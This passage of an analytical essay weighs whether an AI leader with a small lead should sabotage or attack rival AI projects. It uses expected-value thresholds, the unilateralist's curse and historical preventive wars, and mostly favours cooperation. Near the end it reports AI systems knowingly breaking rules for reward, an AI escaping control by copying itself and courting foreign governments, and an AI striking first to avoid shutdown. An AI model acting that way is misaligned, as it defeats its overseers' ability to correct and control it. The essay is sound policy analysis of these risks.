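A government can still stop a company in other ways. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its most capable models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). Companies are also in a weak position to claim public authority. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described how Washington was losing patience with AI executives and coming to see them as a political liability.

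An attack by a company would also damage its government's reputation. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. The military researchers saw DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power, although DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by an American company. If an American laboratory sabotaged Chinese projects on its own initiative, the US government might find it very hard to convince Beijing that it had not known.

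The best-known reply to Critch is a reader's remark that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". The people who favour pivotal acts imagine a world where they fear extinction and most institutions don't. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. The reader accepted the dangers of acting alone but was much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading governments.

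Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, defended this position in October 2022 in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*. He would prefer a competent worldwide effort, but since there isn't one, he thinks the task falls to whoever is in a position to prevent the catastrophe. He agrees that a small group must not decide humanity's future. In his view, such a group should end the emergency and then hand over the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress and doesn't lock in anyone's present values.

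Soares's plan is a good answer to the worry that the rescuers would rule badly, but it doesn't give anyone else a say in the attack itself. Other people would have only the attackers' word that they would give up power afterwards, and Patell and Guest find that kind of promise hard to believe. The plan also assumes a group strong enough to make the whole world safe, which a leader with a small lead is not.

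Another reader of Critch's essay described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which the less someone has of one, the more they need of the other. Somebody who could build an all-powerful, obedient AI in a basement could act without anyone's agreement, and a person who already ruled the world would need no special technology. Everyone else needs some of both. A leader with a three-month technical advantage needs a great deal of political support.

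### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each laboratory decide for itself whether to act is risky, even if all of them have good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) explains why. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges its value separately, the action happens if just one of them thinks it worthwhile. The person who acts tends to be the one who overestimated the benefits most. The group therefore acts too often, even if its members are careful and want the same thing.

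Suppose five laboratories could each attack all the others. An attack would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The probability that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To bring this down to 10%, each laboratory would have to reduce its chance of error to about 2%.

The curse is worse when leads are small. If one laboratory were years ahead, nobody else could make the attempt, and only that laboratory's error would matter. When several laboratories are within weeks of each other, they all reach the necessary capability at about the same time.

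Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position move towards what the group as a whole would do. The group's members can compare their reasons before anybody acts, or defer to a vote or an institution. If they can't talk, each can consider why others with the same opportunity have held back. A laboratory director who has concluded that an attack is necessary, but sees that no other director has attacked, should become less confident in that conclusion.

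The advice to defer has limits. Laboratories hire from the same circles and read the same arguments, so their errors are correlated. The chance that at least one of them errs is therefore below 41%, but their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. Deference makes sense only if the other laboratories have thought about the question. The reader who complained that humanity has no plan would say that most of them haven't, but that objection is weaker now than it was in 2022. By late 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly discussing the loss of control over AI and asking for regulation.

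Letting every member of a group block an action creates the opposite danger. If a good agreement needs the consent of 20 countries, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, it passes only about 12% of the time. An institution that can act in an emergency therefore can't give every member a veto.

### Force under a treaty

Anybody who proposes cooperation has to explain what would happen to a country that refused. Yudkowsky asked Critch about this, and also asked whether the plan included drones that would kill political leaders who resisted, and who would control the drones. He explained that he had used the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Another reader suspected that the electromagnetic pulse devices in Critch's "AI immune system" would in practice be warheads, so that responding to a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia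 would mean firing a missile at it. A third pointed out that a crude detector must either shut down many harmless computers or miss some dangerous ones.

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues in MIRI's technical governance team published a much more specific proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Members would track AI chips and keep all but the smallest clusters in facilities that inspectors could monitor. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

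The draft openly sets out how members could enforce it. If a country or company built dangerous AI anyway, they could start with measures such as trade restrictions and go as far as cyber sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. Members would agree beforehand not to retaliate against measures that followed the rules or treat them as aggression.

A missile strike on a data centre does the same damage when a treaty allows it, but the owner would have known the rule and could have avoided the attack by obeying it. The other members would also have promised not to retaliate, and retaliation is one of the main dangers for a leader that acts alone. The treaty helps less if the target never joined. Russia, for instance, would not feel bound by an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and its nuclear deterrent would be unaffected. Even so, it would face a coalition that included both leading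 AI powers, and it could not turn to one for help against the other. Mutual assured AI malfunction also relies on sabotage, but without any prior agreement on when it is allowed.

A treaty may come too late. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one participant expected AI to go from matching the best scientists to surpassing all of them in only one to five years. He thought most hopes for governance depended on having something more like fifty. A more hopeful reader replied with examples from arms control. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968, and countries signed the convention in 1972. The United States and Russia negotiated New START, a nuclear treaty with inspections, in about two years.

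The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker example than it looks because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale. New START is closer to what an AI treaty would need to be, but it built on decades of earlier agreements. If AI able to replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect, even two years of negotiation would be too long. An attack by a leader with a small lead might delay a determined rival by only a month or two, which would not give negotiators enough time. But governments can still reach an agreement after rivals catch up and the leading company loses its chance to act alone, until somebody builds an AI that nobody can control.

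Another reader pointed out that a rule can make a careful project less likely to cause a disaster without making a disaster less likely overall. If inspections and committees slow the careful project too much, a careless one will overtake it. This is a serious objection to rules that bind only one company or country, but a much weaker one to rules that slow everyone equally.

### The cooperative route in 2026

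Several events in 2026 show how strongly people at the leading companies want to avoid acting alone. On 28 July, employees of these companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and soon passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

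As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked for preparation for future coordination and did not yet ask anyone to change pace. The request was cautious, and they gave up little by making it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the underlying problem as a growing consensus that AI might soon need to slow down, although no laboratory could reasonably do so alone. The letter is still evidence against the fear that people close to the technology would see no alternative to force, because the signatories knew their companies were ahead and went to a government.

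Company leaders followed in September. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

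On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release. Amodei still rejects a complete pause.

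A company would want the waiting period set by law because leads are only days or weeks, and an American company that waited 60 days alone would probably fall behind. Anthropic did adopt a shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and had put off the initial training of its next model by six weeks. In Patell and Guest's terms this looks like a sunk cost, which an aggressive company might also accept. But delaying also reduces the lead a company would need for an attack, so it is a better signal than spending money. Competitors would have to take Anthropic's word for the delay unless the outside evaluators could confirm it.

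David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning big companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. He argued that large laboratories with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while firms with many small, specialized models can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) had raised a related objection to the September essay. He accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but asks who should set the pace, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

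Sacks's objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost small firms proportionally more, unless the law exempts small models. The waiting period mostly burdens the leading companies, because they use each model to build the next. Karpf's objection is harder to answer by adjusting the rules, since it concerns who writes them. It also applies much more strongly to a pivotal act. If a company's critics won't accept its proposals for a law that Congress would debate and could reject, they are very unlikely to accept its decision to destroy their computers.

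China may have its own doubts. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with it on safety and has welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But he wants to keep the export controls on chips, and he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to slow down while staying ahead. The American leader would then face the problem Patell and Guest describe, of convincing Beijing that the United States would not misuse a lead it was openly trying to keep.

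The clearest test came in December, with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) had each found while testing unreleased models. A company planning to break into its rivals' systems might have kept them secret. Both companies promptly reported them to the US government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems to the first half of 2027.

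This is close to what Critch recommended in 2022. He expected AI companies to develop surprising capabilities before AGI, and wanted them to show these to influential outsiders who could then help with regulation. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the companies and the government coordinated their statements only after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled the markets.

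The companies probably gave up less through their restraint than it seems. Each weakness was more useful to defenders than to a company with customers to protect, and neither company could have counted on being the only one to know about it. Other countries may have found the announcement less reassuring than Americans did, because the US government, which employs some of the world's most capable code-breakers, learned about the weaknesses before the public did.

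## When acting without a decisive advantage could still be justified

An attack without a decisive advantage usually leaves the leader worse off, but it could still be the right choice if waiting were bad enough. A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. Let S be the value of the world after a successful attack, F its value after a failed one, and W its value if the leader waits. The scale runs from 0 for human extinction to 1 for the best outcome anyone could reasonably hope for. If the chance of success is s, attacking is worth sS + (1 − s)F, which exceeds W when

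s > (W − F)/(S − F)

Suppose S is 0.9, F is 0.2 and W is 0.6. The leader then needs a chance of success above about 0.57. A leader who believes the chance is 0.7 values the attack at 0.69 and goes ahead. If the real chance is 0.4, the attack is worth only 0.48, which is less than W, so the leader has made things worse despite applying the rule correctly. If W is 0.3 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.14, and attacking with a 0.4 chance of success is justified.

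### How much depends on the value of waiting

With s at 0.4, attacking and waiting are equally good when W is 0.48. Two people could agree about the technology, the rivals and the odds, yet disagree about attacking because one puts W at 0.55 and the other at 0.4. Much of the dispute over pivotal acts is a disagreement about W. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction if nobody intervenes, so their W is close to zero. Critch has more hope that governments and companies can manage the danger together, so his W is higher. But Yudkowsky also doubts that any laboratory's AI could be trusted with such an act, which makes s very low too, so a low W doesn't settle whether to attack.

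The example probably overstates how much a low W favours attacking, because F should fall with W. If waiting is bad because a rival will build an AI that nobody can control, the rival can still build it after a failed attack. The table compares a fixed F with an F that is always a third of W.

| Value of waiting (W) | Chance of success needed if F stays at 0.2 | Chance needed if F is a third of W |
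|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | none | 0.12 |

Because F is fixed, the rule favors attacking in the last row even though the attack is certain to fail. People who are very pessimistic about waiting can easily make this mistake if they don't consider the situation after a failed attack.

W must also be the value of the best alternative to attacking, which may be much better than doing nothing. In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy notes that a declining state has less reason to attack if it can find allies, build up its own forces or revive its economy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes sense only against an opponent who is certain to race, and that a state can influence whether its opponent races. If they are right, a leader can raise W by its own conduct.

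A plan to strike can also lower W, the value of waiting, if rivals learn of it. Suppose W starts at 0.6, but rivals discover the plan and hurry, as Critch expects, and W falls to 0.45. With s at 0.4, attacking is worth 0.48, so the plan itself has made attacking better than waiting. The leader would still have done better never to make the plan, because waiting was originally worth 0.6. It should therefore apply the rule before adopting the plan, and allow for the chance that others find out.

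Something similar happened in 1914. In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that Russia mobilized early partly because its leaders knew Germany was considering a preventive war. A Russian general later explained that they had expected Germany to want war before Russia completed its armaments programme in 1917. Russia's mobilization helped persuade German leaders to stop negotiating.

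### How often states act on a window

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often states attack when they see a window. Calculating one would require counting the windows that leaders noticed and let pass, as well as those that ended in war. Van Evera considered such a test too much work and used case studies instead. He found preventive motives in most of the roughly thirty wars he surveyed, and he attributes nine major wars since 1756 at least partly to windows or to false beliefs in them. Because he started from wars, his survey can't show how often windows lead to war.

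Research that starts from shifts in power makes preventive war look less likely. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller (1992) found that such shifts only sometimes led to war. He argued that declining authoritarian leaders preferred preventive war, but that no democracy had ever started one. Levy thinks the claim about democracies is too strong, although he agrees that states often hold back. For example, Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programmes. Levy also knows of no war for which the preventive motive alone was sufficient.

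Lebow goes further in *The Past and Future of War*. In his data on wars since 1648, rising and great powers rarely fought mainly for security and much more often fought for standing. The study for the Office of Net Assessment argues instead that scholars underestimate how common preventive wars are, perhaps because people dislike admitting that dictators act out of fear or that democracies plan to start wars. The two views are partly compatible, because fear of decline could contribute to most wars but decide very few. A window alone probably won't make a government attack over AI, which fits the low probability that Burdette and Demelash give to such a war. It is harder to predict how a company's directors would behave, since all of this research is about states.

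Van Evera judges that many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the states that started them, and that leaders see windows far more often than they exist. He thinks the window Germany saw in 1914 did not exist, and that Japan's in 1941 was real but too small. His examples of success are Japan against Russia in 1904, Israel in 1967 and the United States against Iraq in 1991. On the first day of the 1967 war, Israel destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft and lost 19 of its own 197. Israel had nothing like a decisive strategic advantage, so an attack can succeed without one. But none of the three winners was trying to stop every rival for good, and Egypt attacked Israel six years later.

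The United States in the early 1950s is a closer match for an AI leader with a small lead. Van Evera says it held back partly because it expected its superiority to fade only to equality, and because a war looked costly and unpopular with allies. He concludes that a window of this size can lead a state to take more risks but not to start a war. An AI leader whose rival is about to catch up is in much the same position, unless it also fears that the rival's AI will kill everyone.

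The best historical argument for striking early is probably the Rhineland crisis of 1936, when Hitler sent troops into a demilitarized part of Germany. Many people have since argued that Britain and France should have fought then instead of three years later. According to Levy, the British expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. He also cites Scott Silverstone's argument that British and French leaders feared even a successful war would divide their own countries and leave an unstable peace. If the critics are right, these leaders put W much too high. A leader can't avoid mistakes simply by always waiting.

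### Why leaders overestimate their chances

Past wars are a useful starting point for estimating s. *Why Nations Still Fight* (Lebow, 2025) finds that those who started wars since 1648 won only about half of them militarily and achieved their political goals in about a quarter. If s is 0.25, the attack in the example is worth 0.375, which is well below a W of 0.6 but above a W of 0.3. An attack on AI projects would differ from these wars in many ways, but a leader that thinks its chance of success is 70% should be able to explain why it expects to do so much better.

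Leaders often misjudge their rivals. Van Evera found some false optimism about relative power before every major war since 1740. He thinks the more common error in peacetime is to overestimate the opponent, as Americans did when they feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. But he did not measure peacetime opinion systematically, and one would expect to find overconfidence among states that went to war. Even so, the two errors could be dangerous together. A laboratory might exaggerate a rival's progress when judging how bad it would be to wait, then underestimate the rival's defences when planning the attack. American estimates of the Soviet bomb were also wrong in both directions.

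A leader can't correct a bad estimate by rehearsing the attack on its real targets, as Fearon pointed out about disarming strikes. It may not have time to study the plan either. In September 1941 Japan's leaders set a deadline of 10 October for deciding on war. The deadline slipped, but in late October the army chief of staff still objected that they couldn't "devote four or five days to study". According to Van Evera, the top policy group never seriously discussed whether Japan could win against the United States and Britain. A laboratory with a lead of only weeks would be under similar pressure.

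Secrecy makes it hard to consult the people most likely to find a flaw in a plan. Before the First World War, the German army planned to seize the Belgian fortresses at Liège as soon as it mobilized. It hid the plan so well that Germany's civilian leaders conducted diplomacy believing they would still have time to bargain. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel concealed their planned attack on Egypt from the United States. Van Evera thinks they would not have attacked had they known how strongly Washington would object, but asking would have risked losing surprise. A laboratory planning to break into every other project would have the same difficulty consulting outside engineers or its own government.

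The unilateralist's curse implies that the actor who attacks is also likely to be the one who most overestimates the chance of success. Suppose the real chance is 0.4, and five laboratories make independent estimates that are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.15. The highest estimate will average about 0.57, which is the threshold in the example. So even if no laboratory is biased, the most confident one will think the attack worthwhile about half the time.

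Leaders may also believe in a plan because they need it to work. Lebow found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the uses of force since 1945. He mostly blames false assumptions and wishful thinking, because leaders often ignored relevant information they had. Miscalculations are easier to identify after a failure than after a success, so his figure may be somewhat too high. Levy adds that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Directors who see their shrinking lead as a loss might therefore accept odds they would otherwise refuse.

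One partial remedy is to require a margin. If leaders in this position tend to overestimate s by 0.3, as in the worked example, then before they act their estimate should exceed 0.87 when W is 0.6, and 0.44 when W is 0.3. Nobody knows the right margin for AI, but it should almost certainly be greater than zero.

### A rival about to lose control of its AI

The most serious exception arises when a rival's AI is about to escape human control. Waiting then becomes a much worse option, because it could lead to human extinction. Other governments might also forgive the attack, or join it.

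The leader would need evidence about that particular system. Signs of misbehaviour are not enough, because Rendall and colleagues report that existing AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and the leader's own models may do the same. Experts disagree about whether anyone would detect a badly misaligned AI before it took control.

Suppose that one suspicious project in twenty is about to lose control, and that the leader's warning signs appear in 90% of the real cases and 10% of the others. A warning is then correct only about a third of the time. If it is correct, waiting and failing are both worth nothing. If it is false, waiting is worth 0.6 and failing 0.2, as before. The chance of success needed to justify an attack falls from 57% to about 36%, so a leader with a 40% chance should attack even though the warning is probably false. This is reasonable if attacking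 and waiting are the only choices, but most such attacks would hit projects that were under control.

The leader usually has a third choice, which is to show the rival the evidence. The rival's own engineers would be in danger too, and they could shut the system down faster and more completely than an attacker could. An attack makes sense only if they refuse or can't act in time.

The leader would also have to know where the AI is. If it has already copied itself across the internet, destroying a data centre will achieve little. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such an AI might send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. They also note that an AI that expects humans to shut it down may have an incentive to strike first, so preparations for an attack could cause the escape they were meant to prevent.

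Even a successful attack could be hard to justify afterward because, as the Office of Net Assessment study points out, heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it was real. The leader should therefore give its evidence to credible outsiders before attacking, or the rest of the world will see only an unprovoked attack on a competitor.

### A takeoff faster than expected

The premise that the lead is small would no longer hold in a very fast takeoff, which recent forecasts make hard to rule out. If the leader's AI starts improving itself much faster than anyone else's, s rises, and the leader may even gain a decisive advantage.

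But a leader whose advantage is growing has a reason to delay. Suppose its chance of success is 0.4 today and will be 0.7 in a month. The expected value of attacking is 0.48 now and 0.69 then. Waiting is better unless the chance of a disaster during that month, such as a rival's AI escaping, is above about 30%. It would make sense to consider attacking when the lead stops growing or a rival is about to start its own takeoff.

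The leader would need to know that its acceleration is real, that its rivals have not begun to accelerate too, and that its own AI is safe. Its research records could help with the first. The second requires good intelligence about unreleased systems. The third requires tests, and a fast takeoff leaves very little time for them. According to Levy, leaders may treat the speed of a shift in power as a sign of how large it will be, and a rapid shift may leave them fewer alternatives to force. Fast progress may therefore make leaders more willing to attack even if it has not improved their chances of success.

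### Limited and reversible measures

Export controls on chips change F instead of W. If they fail, the leader has lost some trade and goodwill but has not started a war. The leader also gains less if they work, because they slow the rival without stopping it. Suppose successful controls are worth 0.7, failed ones (F) 0.55 and waiting (W) 0.6. The controls then need only about a 33% chance of success to be as good as waiting.

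This reasoning depends on the rival not responding with force. In July 1941 the United States imposed an oil embargo on Japan. Van Evera describes how this gave Japan a limited time to act, because its oil stocks would last two years at most. In November Prime Minister Hideki Tojo warned his colleagues that within two years they would have no petroleum for military use, and Japan attacked in December. If failed controls lead to war, making F 0.2, the required chance of success rises from 33% to 80%.

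Losing access to chips is in one respect less urgent than losing access to oil, because a data centre cut off from new chips keeps running and falls behind gradually, while a navy without fuel stops. The danger would be greater if the rival believed that the next year of AI progress would be decisive.

Before imposing controls, a leader would need to know how long the rival could manage without the chips, what other suppliers it had, and whether it saw the loss as permanent. The leader should also say what would end the controls. Even this may not be enough, because the rival may not trust the leader, just as Japanese leaders doubted that the United States would keep an agreement once it was stronger.

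Even a small act of sabotage is irreversible, since the attacker can't give back a ruined chip or a lost training run. Levy warns that a limited strike can grow into a full war if the victim responds with force. To be justified, sabotage therefore needs a much higher chance of success than a trade restriction that a government can lift.

### Defensive uses of the lead

A leader can also use its better AI to repair software, protect its own data centres or improve safety research. If the work fails, the world is roughly where it would have been anyway, so F is close to W and the threshold is close to zero. Such work is strictly an alternative to preemptive action, and it raises the value of waiting.

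Strong defences also make windows smaller. In Van Evera's example, one side starts with half the other's forces and ends up with twice as many. If an attacker can win with slightly less than a two-to-one advantage, this shift is very dangerous. If an attacker needs three to one, neither side can conquer the other before or after the shift, so neither has a reason to hurry. By the same logic, a rival's progress in hacking would matter less to a leader whose systems were very hard to break into.

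Even a defence can threaten others, because a leader that is safe from retaliation can attack more freely. Van Evera thinks that defending whole populations against nuclear attack would create greater dangers than it removed. The leader therefore needs evidence that the defence does not take away a rival's ability to respond, and that the same tools can't easily be used to attack.

Sharing the benefits is one way to provide this evidence. If the leader finds a hole in widely used software and helps everyone, including its rivals, repair it, the leader gives up one way of breaking into their systems. Rivals can check the repair for themselves, though they can't check whether the leader has kept other holes secret.
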